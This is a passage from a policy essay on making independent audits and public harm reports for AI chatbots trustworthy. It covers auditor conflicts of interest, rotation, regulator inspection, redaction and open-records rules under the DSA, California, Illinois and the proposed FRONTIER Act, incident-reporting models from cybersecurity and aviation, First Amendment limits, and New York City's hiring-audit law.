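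A ban on result-based fees rules out a contract that pays $1 million for the audit and another $200,000 for a favorable opinion, but it doesn't affect the $600,000 an honest auditor could expect to lose in future business. Payment in advance helps a little more, because the company can't withhold payment when it sees a draft it dislikes. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required companies to pay for their ratings upfront, though the companies still chose which agency to use.

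### Selling other services to the same company

An auditor that also sells consulting to the company it audits has more to lose by displeasing it. The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the services that auditors can sell to the listed companies they audit.

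The DSA has a similar limit, but the company has to check that its auditor complies. Under the European Commission's rules, other services include advice on internal controls, staff training, software development and content moderation, as well as tests that a firm carries out for the company's internal use. Specialist evaluators often test an AI model for its developer before release. If the same evaluator later audited the model's safeguards, it would be judging its own work. The DSA would make it wait a year, but the Illinois act contains no such rule.

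The European rules do not exclude a firm that audits the company's accounts. EY was already Meta's financial auditor when it audited Facebook under the DSA. Allowing this is defensible, since a financial audit isn't advice and the firm knows the company's systems. But a firm that earned $20 million a year from auditing a company's accounts and $1 million from a harm report would have a strong reason not to upset the client over the smaller job. A law could exclude the financial auditor or, if that left too few candidates, make the regulator re-check more of that auditor's work.

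### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation rules require a company to change auditors after a set time. The DSA's limit is ten years, long enough for an auditor charging $1 million a year to earn $10 million from one company. Gujarat's limit was three years, and its auditors still filed false reports, probably because a firm that had to leave one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win work at another.

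Rotation also has a drawback, since a new auditor has to learn how the company stores and labels its conversations and may miss things in its first year. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation during the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out. For harm reports, a single term of about four years would be a reasonable compromise if the company could neither renew it nor end it early without the regulator's consent. The auditor would then gain nothing from this client by being lenient.

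A cooling-off period sets a minimum time between a person auditing a company and working for it. Without one, an auditor could check a developer's figures and take a job with the developer a few months later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. The DSA article, the Illinois act and the federal compliance audit rules have no equivalent.

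The rule should also cover people who move from an AI company to an audit firm. For example, an engineer who built a chatbot's suicide classifier at OpenAI shouldn't audit that classifier a few months after joining an accounting firm.

### Assignment and pooled fees

All the rules in the table let the company choose its auditor. Taking that choice away would do the most to remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor can't win work by being lenient if the company has no say in who gets it. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly, so a legislature would have few working models to copy.

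For harm reports, assignment could work as follows:

1. Qualified firms register with the regulator and state how many audits they can take on and which AI companies they have ties to.
2. The regulator excludes conflicted firms and draws one at random for each company, giving larger firms more chances.
3. The company can object only by naming a specific conflict or a missing skill, and the regulator decides.
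4. The firm keeps the company for the full term, unless the regulator removes it.

Developers would reasonably worry about opening their databases to a firm they hadn't chosen. They could still require secure premises and confidentiality agreements, but they shouldn't be able to reject a firm because it had been strict with a competitor.

If only two or three firms qualify, a random draw adds little, but it still matters that the company doesn't choose.

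If the regulator pooled fees from all the companies and paid every auditor at published rates, an auditor's income would not depend on the goodwill of the company it audits. Part of this system already exists in Illinois, where the act requires large developers to share the cost of administering it. The FRONTIER Act would also charge them fees, to pay for a register of developers. Neither text uses this money for audits, but a legislature could extend the fees to cover them.

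If labeling conversations cost $27 million a year for 15 companies, an equal split would be $1.8 million each. Shares based on the number of users would be fairer, because a company whose chatbot has 300 million users can afford more than one whose chatbot has 35 million. The regulator also has to set the fee high enough to cover the audit. A fee that paid for labeling 2,000 conversations when the audit needed 9,000 would lead to the same kind of guesswork as the cheap audits in Gujarat.

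### What inspection added after Enron

A regulator can also check the auditors' work. Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and found them satisfactory, and the result became public a month after Enron's bankruptcy. A firm that wrote a harsh review might get one in return, so reviewers had a reason to be lenient.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced peer review of listed companies' auditors with inspection by a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. Most of the PCAOB's funding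 is pooled from a fee on listed companies, although auditors are still paid directly by the companies they audit.

In 46% of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts or internal controls. The PCAOB picks many of the riskier audits to inspect, so this isn't the failure rate for all audits.

Inspection appears to improve audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some from countries that allowed the PCAOB to inspect their auditors and some from countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients manipulated their profits less. The two groups had not differed in this way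 before inspections began. These are indirect signs of quality, and countries differ in other respects too, but the evidence fits what happened in Gujarat, where auditors became more accurate once they knew that someone might check their work.

Inspectors can also become too close to the firms they inspect. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, and some of its partners obtained confidential lists of the audits that the inspectors planned to examine. The firm improved its papers on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal exams. An AI regulator should therefore choose its samples at the last minute and impose a cooling-off period on its inspectors.

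Inspection would be easier for harm reports than for factories, because an inspector's clinicians can label the same conversations that the auditor labeled. An inspector who rechecks a factory's smoke can never repeat exactly the same measurement, since the smoke changes from day to day.

Suppose reviewers re-label 300 replies to suicidal users and disagree with the auditor about 40 of them. Clinicians often disagree about such replies, so 40 disagreements alone are little evidence of bias. If the auditor was more lenient in 21 of the 40 cases and stricter in 19, these are probably ordinary differences of opinion. If the auditor was more lenient in 36, chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern. The regulator could base accuracy bonuses on the same comparison, as long as it penalized excessive strictness as well as leniency.

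The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of such a system for IVOs. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, and IVOs would have to keep their supporting materials for five years and hand them over on request. But the bill does not require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, so the original IVO could confirm its own findings. The GAO's yearly report on IVOs would cover their independence but wouldn't involve checking their work. The Illinois act gives the state no right to see an auditor's working papers.

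### Jobs and shares at AI companies

People who evaluate AI systems often come from the same small group as those who build them. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Experience inside a company makes someone a better auditor, because they know where the logs are and which questions the company would rather not answer. But an evaluator who hopes to get a much better-paid job at Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

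The cooling-off period should depend on the person's role. Two years would be reasonable for the lead auditor who signs the opinion. A psychiatrist who labels conversations for a few weeks has little influence over the final figure and probably no plans to join a technology company, so a cooling-off period would achieve little.

Shareholdings threaten auditors' independence more in AI than in most industries, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares that can become worth millions of dollars. A former employee who joins an auditor may have most of their savings in their old employer's shares, and may be unable to sell them if the company isn't listed on a stock market. If they held $3 million in shares, an audit that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost them $30,000.

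Shares in a competitor create the opposite bias. Someone with $3 million of Anthropic shares could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. The bans in Illinois and in the federal compliance audit would not clearly prevent this, because they cover only interests between the auditor and the company it audits. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be independent of the whole AI industry, which is the better test. People who can't sell their shares could still work for an auditor on tasks such as training clinicians, but they shouldn't label conversations or sign opinions.

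### Donors and access

Some evaluators are nonprofits that rely on donations, and their donors may have a stake in the companies being evaluated. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety research, were both early investors in Anthropic.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is an example of how these ties build up. Miles Brundage founded it after leaving OpenAI, and its work includes the assurance levels for frontier audits. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it also disclosed donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

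None of this shows that AVERI is biased, and it works on audit standards and doesn't sell audits. Employees who give money to such a group probably want more scrutiny of their employers. But if a nonprofit with the same funding applied to audit Anthropic, a simple ban on financial interests might not apply, because the two would be connected only through a donor and neither would own any part of the other.

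A law could deal with this by making nonprofit auditors publish every large donation and the donor's holdings in AI companies. It could also limit how much of an auditor's budget comes from people with a stake in the company under audit. A gift of $2,000 from one engineer hardly matters, but an auditor that received 40% of its income from a developer's staff would find it hard to publish a report that hurt those donors. Such limits would fit well in the FRONTIER Act's planned rules on IVO funding. The DSA requires each audit report to include a declaration of interests, though Article 37 doesn't specify whether the declaration must cover donors.

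Access to models can make an evaluator as dependent on a developer as money can. METR has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and free computing credits. An evaluator that can study a model before release produces more interesting research, which attracts staff and donors. After a critical report, the developer could end that access without breaking any contract or law, and the evaluator would lose these benefits.

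A legal right of access solves the problem only for the audit itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to disclose in its report any material limits on its access. But the developer could still choose a different IVO next time, or exclude the first one from voluntary research on its next model. One remedy would be to require developers to offer all registered auditors research access on the same terms, and to explain any withdrawal of that access to the regulator.

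### Would strict rules leave enough auditors?

These rules could disqualify nearly everyone who understands the subject. Many of the best evaluators have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or depend on a donor who owns them. Large accounting firms sell consulting to many technology companies. If a developer used one of the four largest firms for its accounts and bought advice from two others, a ban on auditors doing any other business with the developer would leave only one of the four eligible, and that firm could set its own price.

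The objection is much weaker for societal harm than for catastrophic risk, because most psychiatrists, statisticians and labor economists have no ties to AI companies. The rules can also be narrower than a general ban. The DSA restricts only services related to the audit, so a firm that advises a developer on tax can still audit it. A law could bar a former Google employee from working on Google's audit but let them work on OpenAI's after selling any Google shares.

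The European Commission rules also let several organizations share an audit. Each must be independent, but only the group as a whole needs to have all the required skills. An accounting firm and a university hospital could therefore audit a harm report together without recruiting anyone from an AI company. Someone with a conflict of interest could still explain how the databases work, and the audit report would name them and their role.

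Stricter rules don't always drive auditors away. In both years of the Gujarat experiment, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, even though it involved random assignment and surprise checks. But it also paid nearly twice the usual fee. A regulator that controlled a pool of fees could also attract new auditors by paying more.

If there still aren't enough independent experts, the regulator could grant exceptions. It should publish each exception with its reason and end date, and re-check a larger share of that auditor's work. For example, a former OpenAI engineer might be the only available person who could test whether a classifier had missed a new kind of conversation. The regulator could let the engineer run the test for one year and have a second team repeat it.

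## What the public sees and what only the government sees

The public may learn very little even from an honest audit. The laws on AI audits let a company redact parts of the report before publishing it, and in Illinois the state receives the same redacted copy as the public. Some secrecy is necessary, and a reporting law can put sensitive material in a confidential annex that only the government sees, but it has to stop companies from hiding their failures there.

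### Reasons to keep something secret

Publishing some parts of a harm report could reveal a trade secret, expose a security weakness, teach criminals a method or identify a user. Few of its figures carry any of these risks.

| Content | Reason for secrecy | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who show signs of suicidal intent | None, unless the group is tiny | Everyone |
| Share of those users who received a dangerous reply | None, unless the group is tiny | Everyone |
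| Error rates of the self-harm classifier | Very little | Everyone |
| Scam messages that the fraud classifier misses | Criminals could copy them | Government, auditor |
| A flaw that lets outsiders read stored conversations | Hackers could use it | Government, auditor, and everyone once the company has fixed it |
| Amount of processing each business customer bought | Trade secret | Statistical agency, auditor |
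| Text of users' conversations | Privacy | Auditor, under a duty of secrecy |

If 12% of suicidal users received a dangerous reply, publishing that figure would hurt the company's reputation, but nobody could use it to copy the chatbot, break into it or identify users. OpenAI voluntarily published its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it would have trouble arguing that next year's figure is a trade secret.

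A company may have a better reason to hide its number of users, since investors would notice a fall. But readers need that number to judge the rates, and the DSA already requires large services to publish their user numbers in the EU.

Prevalence rates become a privacy problem when the group is small. Suppose a report breaks its figures down by state, age and language, and one cell covers 11 Tagalog-speaking teenagers in Wyoming, three of whom showed signs of suicidal intent. A teacher might guess who they are. The company should withhold that cell, and probably a second one, because a reader with the total for Wyoming teenagers and the figures for every other language could find the missing number by subtraction.

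How much of a classifier's error rates the public should see depends on the harm. If the classifier that detects suicidal users misses half the cases in Spanish, a company can safely publish that, because those users aren't trying to get past it. But a fraudster who learned the same about the fraud classifier would switch to Spanish. For fraud, the company could publish the overall error rate and put the breakdown by language in the government-only annex.

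Some material is too sensitive for the public but useful to people outside government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that information on how a company builds and deploys its models should go only to government. Information on harms, safety tests and safeguards would also go to independent experts who can keep it secure, and to other developers that contribute their own information. The list of missed scam messages would suit this wider sharing, because a second developer could use it to test its own classifier.

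The proposal would have to change for harm reports, because it puts usage statistics in the government-only category. Without those statistics, the outside experts could see that a chatbot had given 500 dangerous replies but not whether it had a million users or a hundred million. Kolt and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a method for making a model behave safely is both a safeguard and part of how the company builds the model.

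### Who may redact, and who can object

In all the laws, the company makes the first redactions. Article 42 of the DSA requires the largest services to publish their risk assessment, their measures against the risks and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. A company may remove material that could reveal confidential information about itself or its users, cause significant security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must send the complete reports, with its reasons for the removals, to the European Commission and to the regulator in its EU home country.

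The American texts are less consistent. SB 53's wording here comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws.

| Rule | DSA, Article 42 | SB 53 | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document at issue | Audit and risk assessment | Safety framework and model reports | Compliance audit | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
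| Who must get an explanation of redactions | Regulators | The public, as far as secrecy allows | The public, as far as secrecy allows | The public | The public |
| Who in government gets the full version | Commission and national regulator | Nobody has a stated right | Nobody has a stated right | Under Secretary, though the text conflicts | Under Secretary, and the US Attorney General on request |
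| Special procedure to challenge redactions | None | None | None | None | Review by the Under Secretary |

A weakness of the Illinois audit is that nobody in government is guaranteed access to the original. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can also request access to the report, but the Illinois General Assembly text gives them access only "with redactions". *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, confirms that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

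Suppose an auditor finds that a company's safety chief objected to a release and that managers ignored the objection. The company redacts the paragraph and describes it as "trade secrets: internal processes". The attorney general could perhaps demand the original in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate, and the best reason is in the redacted paragraph.

The legislators may not have intended to leave the state without access to unredacted audits. The act exempts unredacted audits "in the possession of" the two offices from open-records requests, which would be pointless if the state could never hold one. Companies must also keep an unredacted copy for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. One sentence giving the state access to that copy would fix this.

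California has a similar weakness. SB 53 requires a company to keep for five years the information it redacts from its safety framework and model reports, but has no provision that lets the state ask for it. Ziosi describes the California approach as "trust but verify", in which government bodies check what companies claim. Officials can't do that, however, when the evidence for a claim is redacted.

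The permitted grounds for redaction matter as much as access. California and Illinois allow redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The FRONTIER Act adds a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This exemption makes some sense for a filter against biological weapons, because a terrorist could study a description of the filter. Under a law on societal harm, however, a company could call its suicide safeguard a risk-prevention mechanism and redact how often it failed. A reporting law should therefore list the figures that a company may never redact.

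### Two routes to the Under Secretary

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive compliance audits and IVO assessments by different routes. The route for assessments is much better.

A compliance auditor would give the full report to the company. Within 30 days, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports. Section 4 of the act would also require the company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions.

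But the clause on access to the audit would give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted report on request. A company could argue that this clause overrides the general rule because it is specific to audits. The U.S. House of Representatives text more naturally means that the general rule still applies, because it covers every report published under section 4. On that reading, the Under Secretary would automatically get the full audit but the Attorney General would not, even though the Attorney General is the official who would take the company to court.

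An IVO would send its full assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not remove anything from the government's copy. The Attorney General could see the full assessment and its supporting materials on request. State attorneys general might not be able to, because one clause lets them opt in to receive IVO assessments but another has the company send them redacted ones.

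Section 5 would also let a company remove material from an assessment only "to the extent reasonably necessary", a limit that section 4 lacks. Its list of grounds for redaction adds personal information and mentions a confidential annex, but the bill has no rules on who would write the annex or what belongs in it.

If the Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general thought a redaction in an assessment was too broad, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could compare the redacted passage with the original. A newspaper, a researcher or the family of a dead user could not request a review. The bill has no equivalent review process for compliance audits.

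A law on harm reports should use the section 5 route for everything. The auditor would send the full report directly to the regulator, and the company would have 30 days to propose redactions, with a reason for each. If the regulator rejected a redaction, the company could appeal to a court before publication. Anyone should be able to request a review, but the regulator would need the power to dismiss repeated requests about the same passage.

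### When someone files an open-records request

Giving a document to the government can make it public. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request an agency's records, and the agency has to release them unless an exemption applies. States have similar laws.

California and Illinois exempt from public disclosure reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. Illinois also exempts any unredacted audits and auditor's working papers that the state obtains.

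Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act would exempt from FOIA the IVO assessments, summaries and supporting materials disclosed to the Under Secretary "pursuant to this section". The exemption therefore doesn't cover the incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risks and unredacted copies of compliance audits that fall under section 4. Section 4 provides for confidential submission of incident reports and risk summaries, and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff who needed to know. These rules govern how the department handles the documents internally, and they don't clearly override FOIA.

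Companies would still have some protection under FOIA's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would probably cover much of an incident report. But the department would have to justify each refusal, and a judge might order it to release part of the report. A developer's lawyers could respond by putting as little as possible in the first version.

Even the section 5 exemption may have a drafting flaw. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new law that creates this kind of exemption to cite section 552(b)(3), the paragraph that covers such exemptions. The FRONTIER Act cites only section 552. A court might still honor the obvious intention, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by citing the paragraph.

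The larger gap in confidentiality comes from the copies states would hold. Attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports, and each state's open-records law would apply to its copy. If 30 states opted in, a journalist could send the same request to all of them and would need only one to agree. Congress avoided this problem in a law on cyberattacks by exempting reports from state and local open-records laws as well as from FOIA.

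Any disclosure exemption for a harm report should cover only the annex. If it covered the whole report, the regulator could refuse to release a prevalence rate that the company had forgotten to publish.

### What the cyber reporting law protects

That law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The government had relied on voluntary reports until major attacks, such as the one on Colonial Pipeline, raised concerns about that system, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies in critical industries will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

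The duty isn't in force yet because CISA must first issue a final rule on who must report and what they must report. It proposed one in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and less overlap with other federal rules.

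Congress wrote the confidentiality rules into the law itself, so they don't depend on CISA. U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* contains the main protections:

- Federal agencies may use a report only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident.
- No government may use information it obtained solely through a report to CISA to regulate the company that filed it, unless the government accepts such reports as a way of meeting its own reporting rules.
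- Nobody can sue a company for having submitted a report.
- Courts and regulators may not admit the report as evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit can't demand a copy. The same goes for documents that the company created only to prepare the report.
- CISA must remove the victim's name before it shares information from a report with the public or with other companies.

These rules protect the report but keep the underlying facts available. If hackers steal a hospital's records, patients can't use the hospital's report to CISA against it in court, but they can still demand its server logs and internal emails. Prosecutors can use the report to help find the hackers but must get their evidence elsewhere.

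An AI law could protect incident reports in a similar way. Suppose a company tells the regulator within three days that its chatbot discouraged a suicidal woman from calling her sister. If her family could use that report in court, the company's lawyers would probably make it vague. With protection like CIRCIA's, they would have less reason to, and the family could still obtain the conversation itself. SB 53, the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act contain no comparable protection. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's act, according to Latham & Watkins, but a family suing under ordinary injury law might still demand the report from the company.

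Two of the CIRCIA protections would be harmful if a legislature copied them unchanged. The ban on using reports to regulate makes sense for the victim of a hack, which the government wants to help. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous replies is more like a carmaker that sold cars with faulty brakes, and a regulator that learned of the fault from the company's own report should be able to order a repair. The regulator could still promise lower penalties to companies that report early.

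The ban on evidence is also too broad. Read literally, it covers any trial, which could include a company's trial for lying in its report, so an AI law would need an exception for false reports. The ban shouldn't cover the periodic figures either, because it would be absurd to stop a jury from hearing a number the company had published on its website.

The list of permitted uses, however, is worth copying. Annexes and case files may contain details of people who told a chatbot about their drug use or immigration status. Without such a list, another agency could ask for these records and use them against those people. A reporting law could limit use of the records to preventing harm from AI systems, enforcing the law itself and responding to a specific threat to someone's life.

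SB 53 and the Illinois act are much looser. Officials may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, as long as they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. They don't have to consider the risks to users' privacy.

Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives sensitive reports should have good information security, enough expertise to understand them, independence and the power to act. They suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of information. A health department could read the annex on self-harm, and a consumer protection agency the one on fraud, without either seeing the whole report.

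### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation offers an older model. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

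The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting program the next year. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA still runs the program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it.

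A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can send NASA a description of what happened. NASA staff contact the pilot if they need more detail, remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the pilot's name as a receipt. They warn the FAA and airlines about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports in a public database.

If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, the receipt can protect the pilot from a fine or suspension. This applies only if the mistake was accidental, the pilot sent the report within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

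The system is good at finding hazards, but it can't show how common they are. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots have more reason to report a mistake they think the FAA may have noticed. If reports of wrong altitudes doubled, pilots might be making more mistakes or just reporting more of them. Removing the names also makes it impossible to use the reports to compare airlines or punish a bad one.

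This model would suit near misses, which the frontier laws mostly leave out, but not periodic harm figures, which are meant to measure and compare. Suppose a chatbot begins to explain a method of suicide to a teenager and a second filter blocks the reply before she sees it. Nobody was hurt and no outsider would find out, so the developer has little reason to report the incident to a regulator that could fine it. It might tell a separate body that could not fine anyone and would pass on the lesson without naming the company.

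Protection from suspension is a strong incentive for pilots, whose livelihoods depend on their licenses, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may care more about bad publicity than about a fine. The body that receives near-miss reports would therefore need to keep names secret more than it would need to offer immunity. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024) already exempts voluntary reports about critical infrastructure, including the sender's identity, from open-records requests if the sender attaches a statement asking for protection. It doesn't clearly cover a chatbot's near misses.

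### The constitutional limit

An American law also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are most tolerant of rules that make a company disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own products, such as the ingredients of a food. A law that makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject usually has to pass the much harder test of strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

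The main obstacles are two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both were early rulings on whether California could enforce a law while a lawsuit continued.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to send the state attorney general reports twice a year for the state to publish. Companies had to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give figures on the posts they had flagged in each category. The court ruled that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies reveal their opinions on politically charged subjects. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce them.

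*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law to protect children online. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess in writing whether the service could expose them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found that this requirement, too, was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies give opinions on what might harm children and effectively act as censors for the state.

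California argued that the assessments were confidential because companies only had to give them to the attorney general on request. The court replied that the First Amendment can still apply when only the government receives the speech. In 2021 the Supreme Court had struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their main donors to the attorney general, even though the state was supposed to keep the names secret. Putting a questionable requirement in a confidential annex therefore won't make it constitutional.

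The wording of the requirement matters more. A law that made OpenAI assess whether ChatGPT harms democracy would look much like the one in *NetChoice*. It would be far easier to defend a requirement to count the test questions on polling dates that ChatGPT answered wrongly, because the right date isn't a matter of opinion. Figures on suicidal users fall in between, because clinicians disagree about some replies. But if the regulator writes the definition, the company only has to count the cases that meet it, without endorsing it. The report could include a sentence making this clear, and the company should be free to publish its objections.

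"Misinformation" would be the riskiest category because it is similar to the disinformation figures in *X Corp.* An American law that copied the DSA's written risk assessments would be vulnerable for the reasons given in *NetChoice*. Legislators who want a law to survive in court should therefore prefer narrow harm metrics to broad essays about risk.

Later decisions leave room for such a law. In August 2025, in *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report large price increases, and the reasons for them, to the state. The court treated the reports as commercial speech, which has weaker protection. A company's report on how its chatbot treats customers may be closer to a report on drug prices than to one on hate speech.

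Social media companies also have a stronger argument than AI companies, because deciding which of other people's posts to carry is a kind of editing. It is less clear that a chatbot's replies are protected speech at all. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat them as protected speech in a lawsuit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old. That ruling was preliminary, and other courts may disagree.

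In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it compels speech and takes trade secrets. A harm reporting law would likely face the same challenge, so it would help to include a clause that lets courts strike out one metric and leave the rest in force.

### Named figures, anonymous cases

The best argument for secrecy is that it encourages candor. A company that has to publish every mistake has a reason not to look for mistakes, and its staff may stop writing them down. This argument is strong when applied to reports of incidents and near misses, because the regulator depends on what the company chooses to tell it. It is much weaker for periodic figures, because the law would fix the method and an auditor would check the result.

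Publication matters most when the official recipient is weak, busy or too friendly with the industry. NCMEC knew of the problem with its "Generative AI" reports, but the misleading total stayed in circulation until a journalist and an outside researcher investigated. Most of the criticism of the DSA audits came from people who had read the published reports. If the reports had gone only to the Commission, few outsiders would have known that auditors had skipped the most important duties.

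The usual compromise is an anonymized summary of incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must report every year, from January 2027, anonymized, aggregated information on critical safety incidents, and Illinois must do the same from January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar federal report by January 2028. These reports go to legislators and the governor or president, and none of the three texts explicitly requires anyone to publish them.

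IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the paper by Kolt and colleagues, recommends removing companies' names from potentially damaging information to protect their reputations under a voluntary system. In a compulsory system, removing names would make the periodic figures much less useful. Suppose five chatbots have the same number of suicidal users. Four give dangerous replies to 1% of these users and the fifth to 16%. An anonymous summary would give the average, 4%, and a parent choosing a chatbot would not learn which one to avoid.

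Harm reports should name the company beside each rate but keep descriptions of individual cases anonymous. A useful description would include what the user asked, which safeguard failed and how the company fixed it, so other developers could check for the same fault.

Cases are hard to anonymize when there are so few companies. If a summary described a 14-year-old in Ohio who used a companion app with a voice feature, anyone who followed the news could probably name both the child and the company. The regulator could change details that don't affect the lesson, or wait until it had several similar cases and describe them together. If it waits, other chatbots may still have the same fault, so it should warn their developers privately in the meantime.

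## Getting companies to report truthfully

Suppose a chatbot company reports that it gave 500 dangerous replies to suicidal users last quarter. Its engineers could spend $2 million on a better classifier to detect such replies in Spanish, which would probably find another 300 that the company has been missing. If the managers agree, the next report will show a 60% rise although the chatbot hasn't changed, and newspapers will compare the company with a competitor that ignored its own Spanish conversations. Refusing costs the company nothing, and it breaks no rule unless the law specifies how thoroughly a company must look for dangerous replies.

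A good auditor would find some of the missing cases, but only in a company that reports at all. Two reporting requirements in New York relied on employers to admit something unflattering about themselves, and neither has produced much information.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must tell applicants about the tool. They must also post the audit results on their websites.

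The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates by sex and by race. It is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 200 of 400 men (50%) and 111 of 300 women (37%), the ratio for women is 0.37 / 0.50 = 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.74 and comply.

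*Null Compliance* (2024) found audits from only 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen job applicant might. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions,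 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study's title refers to this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell a violation from an exemption.

The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down before the students began their search. The researchers couldn't find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

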